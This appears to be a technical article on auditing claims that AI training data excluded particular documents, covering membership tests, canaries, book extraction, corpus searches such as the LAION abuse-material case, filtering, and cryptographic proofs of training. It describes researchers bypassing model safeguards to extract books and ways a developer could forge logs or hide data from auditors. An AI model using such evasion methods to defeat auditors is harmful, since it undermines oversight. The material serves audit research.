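- Documents from just before and just after the cut-off date are more alike. But the developer may have collected a particular website long before the official cut-off, so the "before" documents could be absent too.
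- Unpublished drafts resemble the published text, but publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and the alternative was Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia and reviews would still find "Harry Potter" more probable, without having read a page of the books.

The argument is convincing for closed models but weaker for models with a public training recipe, because Banaei and colleagues obtained a nearly identical model without the documents, at least for the last stage of training.

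For a claim of absence, the false-alarm rate matters much less. If the test's sensitivity is 80%, raising the false-alarm rate from 0 to 5% only changes the likelihood ratio of one unflagged document from 0.20 to 0.21. But if the sensitivity is 5%, the ratio is at least 0.95 and the null result is almost worthless. Measuring the sensitivity properly would require training the same model *with* the document, which an outsider can't do either. So the gap that Zhang and colleagues describe undermines claims of absence mainly because it leaves the sensitivity unknown. When the auditor counts flags across a dataset, both unknown rates matter.

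A cooperative developer could make a negative result more informative by giving the auditor, as positive controls, a random sample of documents that it did train on, from the same source and period as the disputed ones. If the test flagged 40% of the controls and almost none of the disputed documents, that would be useful evidence that the disputed documents were not in the training data. The auditor would still have to take the developer's word that the sample was random and that the controls appeared in training no more often than the disputed documents would have.

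In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that these attacks also flag non-members that closely resemble a member. On such lookalikes, which they found in public data or generated, false-alarm rates were up to several thousand times those on the whole dataset. They describe a hypothetical trial in which a developer accused by an auditor discredits the test by showing the judge how many lookalikes it flags. They tested image models, but the problem is probably worse for text, since books and news stories circulate in many versions.

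If a test flags a document, that is evidence that the model trained on it or on something very similar. The flag alone can't refute a developer's narrow claim that a particular file was absent. A verifiable training log would support that claim better than pointing to similar documents would. An auditor should ask whether the claim also covers other editions, quotations and paraphrases before choosing a test.

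### Canaries and watermarks

A data owner can avoid the unknown false-alarm rate by planning ahead. Before publishing the data, the owner picks a random string, called a canary, from a large set and inserts it. Later, the auditor computes the model's loss on the canary and on strings from the same set that the owner never used. If the model did not train on the canary, the canary is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it ranks among the lowest *k* losses out of *N* strings is at most *k*/*N*. With 1,000 strings, a test that checks whether the canary is in the lowest ten has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, whatever else the developer trained on.

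Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds if the owner chooses the canary at random and publishing it does not influence anything else in the training data. A meaningless string in the hidden part of a web page should meet the second condition, because hardly anyone will read or quote it.

The proof covers only false alarms. A missing signal supports non-use only if a model trained on the data would probably have shown one. The developer's software may strip hidden text from web pages before training, which would remove the canary but keep the article. The canary may also appear too few times for the model to memorise it. To measure the test's sensitivity, the auditor needs a positive control, a model of similar size trained on pages with such canaries. The control pages should go through the same cleaning and appear the same number of times.

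Adding more canaries helps less if the same filter can remove them all. Suppose a publisher plants 20, each with a 40% chance of detection if it survives, and data cleaning has a 10% chance of removing them all. At a 1% false-alarm rate, finding no signals lowers the odds that the developer used the data by a factor of only about 10. If the auditor could rule out the filter, the odds would fall by a factor of more than 20,000.

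Watermarking spreads the marker throughout the text. A language model writes or rewrites the text while slightly favouring tokens (words or parts of words) from a secret, randomly chosen "green list". A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference, so the auditor counts the green tokens in its output. A large excess would seldom occur by chance. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an ordinary passage would contain about 9 green tokens, while the watermarked one contains 28. A count that high would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 trillion.

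According to Zhang and colleagues, a watermark can be detected with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carries it. That share is realistic for a fine-tuning set, but 5% of a 4-trillion-token pretraining run is 200 billion tokens, far more than most publishers own. Failing to detect a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a pretraining run left out a small publisher's archive, unless someone has shown that the test works at much lower shares.

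Neither method works for data that was already public without a marker, so developers can't use them to make credible negative claims about such data.

### Text that a model can reproduce

If a model writes out a long, distinctive passage nearly word for word, the simplest explanation is that it trained on a copy. Zhang and colleagues accept such extraction as proof and roughly bound the false-alarm rate by dividing the number of prompts tried by the number of plausible outputs. With 100 prompts and a million equally plausible outputs, the chance of an accidental match is at most about 1 in 10,000. For several paragraphs of a novel, it is practically zero. The inference holds only if the prompt doesn't contain the passage and the passage isn't predictable, as a list of numbers would be.

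Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested this on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They measured how much of a book appeared in the output in long, nearly exact stretches. These are the results of one run per model for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
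|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues also recovered almost all of a second in-copyright book and two older books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They report that Cooper and others had already extracted whole books from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model.

These successes refute any claim that the text of those books was absent from the training data. They don't show where the copies came from, so they can't refute a narrower claim, such as that the developer never used a particular pirated collection.

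The failures are far less informative. Across the eleven in-copyright books, most attempts recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its 4.0% is not evidence that it trained on less of the book than the other models did. The researchers also used different settings for each model and don't claim to have extracted as much as possible.

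A model can also train on a text without being able to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data of one of their models, and 713 of them were. The easiest of those to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Failure to extract a text, even after a serious effort, is therefore poor evidence that the developer left it out of the training data.

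Ahmed and colleagues note that in the two US copyright cases decided by the time they wrote, the judges remarked that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial extraction of their works. A developer would be wrong to present this gap in the plaintiffs' evidence about outputs as evidence about what its training data contains.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers also claim that their models weren't trained on particular benchmarks, since a score means little if the model was trained on the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, which found that leading models had been trained on some of its problems. That is enough to refute a claim that those models' training data excluded the benchmark. It doesn't show that the remaining problems were excluded, because training on a problem doesn't always leave a trace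 that an audit would find.

The order of a benchmark's questions can sometimes serve as a canary. If the questions were published in random order, a model that never saw the file would have a lower loss on that order than on others only by chance. The auditor compares the model's loss on the published order with its loss on, for example, 999 random shuffles. If the auditor flags the model only when the published order has the lowest loss, the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000. Oren and others developed a contamination test based on this principle, and Banaei and colleagues cite it among the methods that work on whole collections.

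The test would miss training on the questions in shuffled order. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 on a reshuffled mix of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles, so the published order would probably have left no trace. The test would also miss training on paraphrased questions and separately published solutions, which Anthropic's filters failed to remove for the AIME questions.

An auditor can often judge a benchmark score without establishing whether the benchmark was in the training data. If the model scores as well on newly written questions of equal difficulty, exposure to the benchmark can't explain much of the original score. If it scores much worse, the original score is unreliable, whatever the developer says about the training data. Equal scores don't prove that the benchmark was absent, because the model may have trained on questions it could have solved without having seen them.

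## Searching the training data itself

If a developer opens its training corpus, an auditor can look for the forbidden data directly, without relying on traces in the model. Reading a random sample is the obvious way to start, but it works badly for rare items. Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 100 forbidden ones, and the auditor checks one million at random. If *g* is the fraction checked and *K* the number of forbidden documents, the chance of missing all of them is about

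(1 − *g*)^*K*

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 100 forbidden ones, and an auditor checks a random sample of one million. The chance that the sample misses all 100 is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs to check about 29.5 million documents. If the corpus contains only one forbidden document, the auditor needs to check 950 million for the same chance of finding it.

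A clean sample can support a claim about proportions. If a sample of one million documents contains no forbidden ones, the 95% upper bound on their share of the corpus is about 3 in a million. In a corpus of a billion documents, that bound allows for about 3,000 forbidden ones. Showing that the corpus contains none requires searching every document.

### What each kind of search misses

Computers can check a billion documents, but someone has to decide what counts as a match.

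| Search | What it flags | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Files identical to one on a list | Any edited copy, and anything not on the list |
| N-gram overlap | Documents that share a run of *n* words with a listed text | Translations, paraphrases and frequent small edits |
| Embedding similarity | Documents close in meaning to a known example | Documents unlike the examples, and short passages in long documents |
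| Trained classifier | Documents that resemble labelled examples | Topics, formats and languages missing from the examples |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a different hash. N-gram searches, which look for shared runs of *n* words, tolerate some editing. But if *n* is 13, changing every tenth word leaves no run long enough to match. A smaller *n* would catch the edited copy but would also flag common phrases.

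An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a document's meaning. An auditor can compare embeddings to find paraphrases, and also translations if the embedding model handles both languages. The auditor has to choose how similar two embeddings must be to count as a match. A cut-off that wrongly flags 1 ordinary document in 1,000 would produce a million false alarms in a corpus of a billion documents.

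Few developers publish miss rates for their searches. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one for a simple word-list search. To remove text related to biological threats from about 410 million web documents, the researchers had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from relevant scientific papers, then flagged every document that contained at least two. On their test set, the search missed 2% of the 10,809 documents it should have flagged, and only 44% of its flags were correct.

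The word list's 2% miss rate probably doesn't apply to web pages. Most of the target documents in the test were scientific papers, or papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The rest were web pages that the list had already flagged, so it could hardly miss them, and including them left the number of misses at about 194. The test therefore doesn't measure how many relevant web pages the list overlooks.

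Even a true miss rate of 2% would leave 2,000 targeted documents in a corpus that started with 100,000 of them. Shilov, Jones and Anil (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models learn more from each example, so a small amount of mislabelled text could create a dangerous capability.

Rerunning the developer's own filter won't reveal what it missed, because the developer has already removed everything it flags. The auditor needs a different kind of search and can measure its sensitivity by planting positive controls, such as translated or paraphrased copies of forbidden documents. If the search finds all 59 planted translations, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of similar translations.

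### Known images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset of 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION, the non-profit that published it, had applied what it called "rigorous filters" for illegal content before release. In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that the dataset nevertheless included child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

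*Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with Thiel about the search. The search began when someone outside his team at the Stanford Internet Observatory sent him a sample of suspicious entries. He checked them with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that uses perceptual hashes, which still match after small changes to an image. He found no matches. An auditor who stopped there would have reported finding nothing in a dataset that contained thousands of suspected images.

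PhotoDNA accepted five queries a second by default, so checking every entry would have taken about 37 years. Thiel started with the images that the dataset's own classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which may lawfully view such material, verified the matches. Thiel then used embeddings to find similar images, which gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates. He also ran a classifier designed to recognise abuse images that are not on any list, and compared exact hashes with a database of known material. According to 404 Media, the study found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them.

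About 30% of the links Thiel tried were dead, so he could not check them. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true total could be two to five times what he had found.

LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared hashes of the dataset's web addresses and image files with about 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, and with further hashes from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links. A random sample of one million entries would have had a 68% chance of missing all of them.

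The hash lists overlapped little. C3P's list matched 1,129 links, the IWF's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. Although C3P's list had 14 million hashes, it missed half of the links that the combined lists found, and the IWF's list missed 99% of them.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many links every list missed. C3P's and Thiel's lists had about 625 matches in common, so C3P's list included about 36% of the links on Thiel's. If it included the same share of all such links, there were about 3,100 in total, nearly 900 more than LAION removed. The true total could be higher, because both lists probably over-represent images that are easy to find, or lower, because some of Thiel's suspected images may not have been illegal. The estimate also leaves out any kind of image that neither list could have included.

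The comparison supports only the claim that no web address or image file in the new release exactly matches an item on the lists LAION received, which were current to July 2024. LAION made the slightly broader claim that the release is free of links to any suspected material known to the IWF and C3P. Exact hashes can't establish that, because a resized copy of a known image has a different hash.

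LAION also called 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to material that its partners knew about, since many of the links were probably dead. That is reasonable, with the same qualification about edited copies. But LAION then argued that the number refutes claims of many thousands of suspected links in the original dataset. A search for known images can't refute a claim that includes unknown ones, and Thiel had already counted more than 2,236 suspected instances.

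LAION also dropped about 65 million entries that had both an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the text, which probably removed some unlisted material. Nobody has measured how much this filter missed, although Thiel had sent LAION hashes for 92 detected images that scored below 0.95.

### Does missing data mean missing ability?

Several leading developers say they filter harmful content out of their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had published precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. Their experiment provides better evidence because they trained otherwise similar models with and without the text that the filter removed.

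Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter removed every document that the word list flagged, about 8% of the pretraining data. The weaker filter did the same until the final 50 billion tokens, when it used a trained classifier to let some flagged documents back in. The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself.

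| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weaker filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 25% |
| WMDP-Bio, each option scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% | 25% |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to about the level of guessing when they could not compare the options, but the filtered models still scored about ten points above guessing when they could. Some of this margin may be test-taking skill, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues had removed 405 items that other models could answer without seeing the question, but clues may remain in the rest. The models may also have worked out some answers from biology that the filter allowed. Even the unfiltered model was weak, so the experiment can't show how much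 a leading model could work out.

The filtered models resisted later training more than ten times as well as models with the best earlier safeguards, which tried to suppress the knowledge after it had been learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over 10,000 steps. However, 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of what the models had trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that this much fine-tuning would cost less than $100.

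O'Brien and colleagues reply that good data may be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That is a fair point about secret weapons knowledge, but it is weaker for published science. The papers in their own fine-tuning set, for example, came from PubMed, a public database.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the removed papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit-breaking, the extra defence that disrupts a model's internal activity, prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the model. A claim based on filtering therefore can't cover a model with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model.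 That limits the harm from looking up a single fact, but a model might still help someone combine or apply many facts.

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. Performance on viral proteins fell, and it fell more in larger models, which suggests that scale doesn't simply make up for missing data.

The loss was uneven, though. In one test, the correlation between the largest model's predictions about mutations and laboratory results fell by 0.34 for retroviruses but by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered model may have learned little about influenza in the first place. Whatever the reason, an auditor who confirmed that the influenza proteins were missing could not conclude that removing them had made the model worse at predicting influenza mutations.

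Maiwald and colleagues restored some of the filtered model's lost ability using only permitted data. Fine-tuning it on laboratory results for non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap on viral proteins and 33% of the gap on a separate group of tests. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance for under $80. The researchers note that their tests measure skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

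A developer can make a capability harder to restore by using the unwanted text in training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted ordinary pretraining with steps that trained the model to predict medical text worse. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the capability in a 1-billion-parameter model as after filtering alone. The claim "we did not train on this text" would be false for such a model, even though the capability would be harder to restore than in a model trained without the text. Auditors should therefore test claims about training data separately from claims about capabilities.

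### How excluded content returns

A model can learn what a document says without training on it. O'Brien and colleagues designed their questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract, so a news story or encyclopedia article with the same few facts might teach a model the answers. Hashes of the original papers won't match those pages, so an auditor who cares about the content should also list distinctive facts from each paper and search the corpus for them in different wordings.

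Synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, can bring content back in the same way, as happened with the AIME answers that got past Anthropic's filters. Its effects can also be hard to predict. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the removed biology papers with false information, hoping to make their filtered models even less knowledgeable, but the models' scores went up in many of their tests. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit clues in the questions.

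In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Suppose a developer excludes 10,000 papers on toxins from Model M's training data, then trains M on five million chemistry answers from an older model that had trained on those papers. A search for the papers would find nothing, but some of the answers could contain their methods. Distillation doesn't have to transfer every capability, though. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Lee and others, who suppressed unwanted capabilities by distilling small models on filtered data. What transfers depends on which outputs the developer keeps, so the auditor has to search those too.

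The auditor also needs to know which model generated each set of synthetic data and what that model was trained on. If the developer bought the data from another company, it may not know. It could truthfully say that its corpus contains none of the papers, but it would have no basis for saying that their content never reached its own model.

### Is the corpus complete?

Even a perfect search covers only the files the developer discloses. LAION-5B was unusually open, but it consisted of image links, many of which no longer worked by late 2023. Someone who downloaded the images then could not have inspected everything earlier models had trained on.

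A search can also miss data added in later training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could train a filtered model on dual-use material fairly efficiently, for example to make a version for trusted users. A dishonest developer could also leave a folder out of the disclosure. Searching the remaining files would not reveal the omission, because they could all be genuine. To rule out an omission, the auditor needs evidence that the disclosed data, and nothing else, produced the model's weights.

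## Proofs covering the whole training run

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would license web data to AI companies for a share of their revenue. The trust would need to check that the companies had trained on no other data.

An auditor could repeat the whole training run and compare the results. But a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined, according to Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They named the problem of verifying training data "proof-of-training-data" and proposed tests that need less computing power.

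### Re-running parts of the training

Under their protocol, the developer gives the auditor the training data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes into a seed. A public procedure uses the seed to set the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document gives a different seed and a completely different order.
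2. The developer trains in that order and saves checkpoints, which divide the run into segments.
3. The auditor re-runs a few segments and measures how far the resulting weights are from the developer's. Hardware noise causes small differences even between honest runs, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance.
4. The auditor checks every segment for signs that the model had just trained on the listed documents.

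These signs come from the model's loss on a document, which falls when the model trains on that document and partly rises again later. If the developer secretly skipped part of a segment, more of the segment's documents will show an unusually small drop in loss. Suppose the drop is below some cut-off for 10% of documents held out of training and for 2% of the segment's documents. Skipped documents behave like held-out ones, so the developer can have skipped at most about 20% of the segment.

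Choi and colleagues ran their main tests on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. With a 1% sample of the data, they could distinguish a complete segment from one missing 5% of its documents. The loss test also detected transcripts that joined the start of one run to the end of another, and checkpoints made by averaging real ones. The tests that need no retraining use about 1.3% as much compute as the original run.

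For a negative claim, the main worry is data that the developer secretly added. The loss test can't detect additions, because the auditor doesn't have the extra documents and so can't measure the loss on them. In the experiments, additions made the weights change more than usual in the affected segment, and re-running that segment gave clearly different weights. But a developer could hide the unusual change by dropping some declared documents to make room for the extra ones. The auditor might then have to choose segments to re-run at random.

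Suppose one of a training run's 100 segments contains hidden extra data. An auditor who re-runs five at random has a 5% chance of picking it, and would have to re-run 95 for a 95% chance, which takes nearly as much compute as the full run. If ten segments contain extra data, re-running five gives a 42% chance of picking at least one, and re-running 25 gives a 95% chance. A dishonest developer would therefore be less likely to be caught if it added forbidden documents in one segment than if it spread them across several.

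Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of data added in a few segments, so the tests can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance and the seed can't fix its order. If a model goes through reinforcement learning after pretraining, the proof wouldn't cover the whole training run.

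### Forged logs

A developer can also produce a log that anyone can reproduce but that doesn't describe the actual training run. Suppose a membership inference test indicates that a company trained on someone's photo. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how the company could respond with a valid log of training without the photo, which the paper calls a proof of repudiation.

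Training updates a model's weights once per batch of examples. For each batch that contained the photo, the company draws 200 random batches from the rest of its data and picks the one that would produce the most similar update. It then re-runs the training with these substitutes, which produces a complete log and a model almost identical to the original.

Kong and colleagues tried this on image classifiers with up to 5.75 million parameters, and it worked for at least 98.8% of the training images in one dataset and 87.8% in another. If a developer that used an item can produce a valid log 98.8% of the time, and one that didn't use it always can, the likelihood ratio of such a log is about 0.99, so the log is practically no evidence that the item was absent.

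The method failed for outliers, because no other batch changes the weights the same way. A developer might therefore find it harder to deny training on a rare weapons manual than on an ordinary news story, though the experiments didn't include language models.

The idea of forgery came from research on deleting people's data from models. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proved that forgery is almost always possible for an adversary who can choose the batch size and draw on unlimited data. Auditors have a better chance of detecting it in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that replacing every example in a batch caused errors several orders of magnitude larger than those between honest re-runs. But replacing one example in 2,000 sometimes caused errors close to those between honest re-runs,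 and a developer hiding a single document needs to replace only one example.

Choi and colleagues' seed blocks this kind of forgery because the forger needs to choose the batches, and leaving one item out of the declared dataset changes the seed and reshuffles them. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) also relies on seeds the developer can't predict, and warns that attackers can exploit the tolerance a verifier allows. *zkUnlearner* (2025) points out that a forger can still replace the hidden example, whatever the order, if another example in the dataset has almost the same effect on the weights. The paper therefore also requires developers to prove how similar the examples' effects are.

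Even with the seed, a developer could declare a dataset without the forbidden item, train in the required order and add the item during training. The auditor would still have to re-run the segment where the item was added to catch this.

### A record of every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) replaces occasional checkpoints with a record of every update. Before each update, the software records hashes of the batch and fingerprints of the weights and of the training algorithm's internal state. After the update, it records the new fingerprints. A random draw then determines whether the software must repeat the update and compare the results. In the tests, it repeated 1% of updates.

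Each entry contains a hash of the previous one and a signature made with a key that expires after a single use. Inserting or changing an earlier entry would break the chain, so entries can only be added at the end.

The software makes the weight fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashing the result. To alter the weights without changing the fingerprint, a developer would have to change many of them, which makes the tampering easier to detect when the software repeats an update.

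Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of added, omitted and substituted data at the levels that published data-poisoning attacks require. They spread the altered data evenly across the run, which makes it easier to catch. If *k* updates use undeclared data and the software repeats 1% of all updates, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^*k*

If an auditor repeats a random 1% of the training updates, the chance of detecting tampering is 1% when one update has been altered and 95% when 299 have. A developer that secretly adds 1,000 short documents will therefore almost certainly be caught if it puts each in a different update, but has a 99% chance of escaping detection if it puts them all in one. They would fit in one update with the batches of about 490,000 tokens that Choi and colleagues used. Repeating every update would prevent this but would roughly double the computation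 required.

The largest model in the tests had 2 billion parameters and trained on two GPUs. Keeping the record slowed its training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. Because the software logs each batch as it arrives, the method might also work for reinforcement learning, but Liu and Sharma tested it only on ordinary pretraining.

The checks an auditor can make depend on what the developer discloses. With open training, where the data, procedure and weights are available, the auditor can check the declared dataset and whether a particular passage was in it. With only open weights, the auditor can check that test questions were not in the training data, but can't check the dataset as a whole. With access only to the model's outputs, neither check is possible. The passage check compares hashes of short runs of tokens, so it would miss a paraphrase.

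The guarantees also require that the verifier has the complete starting weights and that the developer can't tamper with the program that signs the entries. In the fast version, that program runs on the developer's own machine and relies on obfuscation, which makes its code hard to understand or alter. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and their formal proofs assume a stronger cryptographic method. Obfuscation may be enough for an academic leaderboard, one of their proposed uses, but it is weak protection against a large company with a strong motive to cheat.

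A cheating developer could also repeat a run until the random checks missed the cheating, so the verifier has to register every attempt and count an abandoned run as a failure.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies such proofs to a method based on decision trees, sets three requirements for a proof of training. An honest developer must always be able to produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces one must know a dataset from which the stated algorithm derives the model. The proof must reveal nothing about the data or the model beyond their commitments, which are cryptographic fingerprints that fix the data and model in advance.

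To build the proof, the developer rewrites the training calculation as equations between whole numbers and shows that they all hold. Matrix multiplication involves very large sums, which a procedure called sumcheck can verify quickly. Checking a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer replies with a short formula. A developer who lies about the sum will almost certainly fail the final check.

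If the proof covers every update, the auditor no longer depends on spot checks. The weights must be exactly what the algorithm produces from the committed data and the starting weights, so an undeclared document can't have influenced them during the run. The auditor can verify this without seeing the data.

The proofs take a lot of computation and memory, however. Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that AI chips work with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits and must account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on a single GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

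*zkDL* (2023) introduced these proofs for deep learning on small networks, and a 2024 system called Kaizen proved updates to an image classifier. For language models, the published overhead figures are mostly for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. VeriLoRA is one such system, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes another. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how a finished model performs instead of how the developer trained it. The figures below come from different hardware and settings, so they are only roughly comparable.

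| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training update | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training update | VGG-11 image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step | Not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, for the operations covered |

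Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. Even so, proving 1,000 steps on the largest model would take about 69 hours on one GPU, which would be practical for many developers. If the same slowdown applied to pretraining, proving a three-month run would take about 250 years on the hardware used for the run. Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 proposal by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang to certify frontier training with dedicated hardware, but describe it as a formal sketch.

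Proving only some of the training steps takes less computation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove randomly chosen parts of a run. An auditor who relies on them has the same chance of missing a problem as one who re-runs a few segments.

The proofs apply to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, so the developer has to release that version. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, using whole-number arithmetic raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3%.

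Liang and colleagues avoid the burden of proving the training run. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's score on that text. This prevents the developer from adapting the model to the test or substituting a different model. An auditor could use this method to run a membership inference test without seeing the weights, but a null result would be as weak as evidence as one from any other membership inference test.

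### Proving that a document is not in the dataset

A developer with a private dataset may want to prove that a document is not in it without revealing the documents that are. The usual way to commit to a dataset is to build a Merkle tree, which hashes the documents in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. The developer can prove that a document is in the tree by revealing the hashes along its path to the top.

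*Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) points out that an ordinary Merkle tree can't directly provide a zero-knowledge proof of absence, so the paper uses an earlier construction called zero-knowledge sets. The developer follows the path to where the document would be and proves that the place is empty, without revealing the dataset's size or any of its entries.

Like any exact-hash search, this proves only that the exact document is missing. The proof would still be valid if the dataset contained a copy with one extra space. And unless a proof of training uses the same commitment, the developer could have trained on a different dataset.

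### What a valid proof can leave out

A developer with a valid proof for the declared run could still have trained the model on forbidden data before the record began, or started from an existing model that had learned from such data. It could also have used the data in another run or hidden it inside the declared files.

Secure hardware and compute accounting might help with some of these gaps. A trusted execution environment, a type of secure hardware, is an isolated part of a chip that runs a program and signs a statement about what it ran. Compute accounting compares the computing time a developer used with the time its declared runs needed.

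| Method | Training before the record begins | Contaminated starting weights | Undeclared runs | Forbidden content in declared files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | Closed if the seed sets the starting weights | Open | Open | Auditor can search the files |
| Training Witnesses | Closed if the verifier can confirm a random start | Open | Open | Finds exact passages only |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Closed if the proof includes a random start | Open | Open | Proof of absence covers exact documents only |
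| Secure hardware | Closed if the signed program sets a random start | Open | Open | Open |
| Compute accounting | Detects only long training | Open | Detects only large runs | Open |

A developer could train on forbidden data, then present the resulting weights as an untrained starting point. Choi and colleagues prevent this with a seed from which anyone can recompute the starting weights. With a training witness, the verifier has to confirm that the starting weights came from a public random procedure. Checking that they look random is not enough, since Choi and colleagues warn that attackers can get past such statistical checks.

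Akgül and colleagues' proof begins with a public model, and VeriLoRA's largest proofs cover a small add-on to a model with 13 billion parameters. If the original model had trained on the forbidden document, the fine-tuned model could inherit what it learned, and the proof would still be valid. To rule this out, the auditor also needs a proof of the original model's training, starting from random weights.

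Secure hardware could record a full run with much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that this kind of technology can certify that a program ran on a given input, but not that the input is correct. Akgül and colleagues argue that secure hardware can't settle disputes about which data a developer used. They are right if the signed statement covers only the program. If the program also hashes every batch it reads, the result is much like a training witness, except that the auditor has to trust the chip's maker instead of an obfuscated program. This record still can't show how the starting weights were trained, or what the developer did on other machines.

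Undeclared runs matter less if a complete proof starts from random weights, because nothing outside the proof can change the result directly. Choosing the best of 1,000 such runs passes on at most about 10 bits of information, far too little to contain a document. But the developer could train a second model on the forbidden data and add its outputs to the declared dataset. It could also serve customers a different model from the one it proved. Proving that an output came from the audited weights would prevent this substitution, but Xia and colleagues report that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes.

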